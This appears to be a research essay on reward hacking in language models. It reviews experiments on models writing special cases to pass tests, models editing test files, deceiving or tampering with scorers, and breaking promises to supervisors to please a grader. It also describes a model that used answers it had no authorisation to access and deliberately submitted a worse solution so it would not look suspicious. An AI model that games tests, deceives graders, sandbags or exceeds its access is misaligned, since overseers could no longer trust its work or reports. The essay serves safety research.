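*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows that a model can learn to hack without any reward for hacking. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one. The experiment had three steps:

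1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It then wrote them 28% of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions and checked the resulting set by hand.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these solutions, along with the reasoning that preceded them, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

After this training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, hacking fell.

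The likely cause is the reasoning in the training examples. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, although every final program was honest. Training on these texts therefore taught the model to reason about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to, and on new problems it more often acted on that reasoning.

Turner, who mentored the project, takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it. One commenter objected that this view combines two claims. Training on a piece of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely. It is less clear that training strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced an output, because the network may learn an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second. Training a model on the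 programs alone would also have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning, but the researchers did not do this.

The effect depends on how often the model hacked before training. The same training data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why the leading models hack today. Still, their result shows that a hack doesn't prove that training rewarded hacks, and so doesn't prove that the model has learned to want what the hack obtains.

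In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when training rewards hacks. According to Højmark and colleagues, rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can lead it to misbehave in situations unlike those in training. A narrow habit of writing special cases would not spread this way. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

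A method called *inoculation prompting* partly prevents this spread. Developers word the training prompt so that the hack counts as acceptable, which narrows the gap between what they ask for and what they reward. In both studies, the prompt affected what the model learned from an action, so knowing only which actions earned reward would not be enough to predict the model's later behaviour.

### Turner's reply

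Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. Many readers thought reward hacking by language models refuted this. Turner replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. The sorting program with three stored answers is specification gaming, and Turner holds that nearly all observed hacking is of this kind.

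Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step toward changing its own reward function. By his account, Claude changed it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that the experiment tests only whether a model tampers with its reward function. A model could leave the function alone and still choose each action because it expects reward, and Turner knows of no reliable test for that.

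Turner also withdraws his 2022 argument that an agent knows nothing about reward early in its training, so reward can't strengthen thoughts about reward until the agent has formed other goals. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They have also read that clever AI systems seek reward, and may come to act out that description. Turner therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he did before, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

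To count as a counterexample, a model must be trained with standard reinforcement learning and meet two conditions. First, when it can either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without getting reward, it must choose the reward in more than 70% of cases, across varied tasks. Second, it must try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving the process that assigns reward.

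Turner is right that a hard-coded answer doesn't show a desire for reward. But the second test is stricter than his 2022 definition of a reward optimiser, which required only that an agent choose reward over the task. A model can do that without interfering with the reward signal. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive and tamper with a scorer, which goes beyond specification gaming. Their behaviour doesn't settle whether his prediction is correct, because their tasks were often impossible and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

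### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best case against Turner comes from experiments that change a model's beliefs about the grader without changing the task. If the model's goal is a high score, its behaviour should change with those beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers chose this method because a capable model may recognise a test if the prompt simply states the grader's preference. In one trial with such a prompt, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that.

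Early attempts had a flaw. A model that learned that the grader likes single quotation marks in code might conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured

gap = logit(rate of single marks in the first copy) − logit(rate in the second)

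where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the users, and zero if the beliefs make no difference.

To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

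They then applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots favored the grader's preferences more strongly as training went on. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, how strongly the snapshots favored one over the other changed little. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to the grader's preferences specifically, rather than to everyone's.

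In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

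A fixed habit of finishing tasks or a desire for tests to pass would produce similar rates in both columns. Instead, the late snapshot usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. This is close to the choice in Turner's 2022 definition. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the early snapshot's rate of broken promises, but that would not explain why the difference between the two versions grew so much.

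The method also gave higher readings for known reward hackers. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to edit the files containing their tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's supposed preference changed the way these models wrote lists in code. For gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the average shift toward that preference was 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training and 86 after. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. A habit of editing test files would not make a model follow the grader's preferred code style.

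These results make it hard to argue that reward leaves only narrow habits in language models. They don't show that the models want the reward number itself. A model would behave the same way if it wanted the grader's approval, or if it sought that approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the invented documents might not have changed the model's beliefs.

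The experiments changed what the models believed the grader rewards, but not whether they believed a grader was present. The results therefore do not show what the same models would do if they thought nobody was scoring them.

### When stated reasons are not causes

Outside such experiments, researchers have to infer a model's goals from what it does and writes. Turner lists four ways to read a model's statement that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how texts describe AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for its own sake.

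Models also act without stating a reason. In evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of runs therefore included such an action without the matching reasoning. In the study of honest answers, by contrast, the model often wrote that it intended to pass the tests and then wrote an honest program that failed the incorrect test.

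Even when a model states its reasoning clearly, that reasoning may fit several goals. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. The model reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have wanted the highest score that would survive inspection, or to avoid getting caught.

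Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence of causes than reading what it writes. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally, sometimes without mentioning them. When researchers suppressed this representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation affected what the model did. This does not show that the model wanted the grader's approval, because it might have used information about the grader to work out what the task required.

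To test the habit explanation, researchers would also need to know what training had reinforced. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed having outside investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the Hugging Face agents because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.
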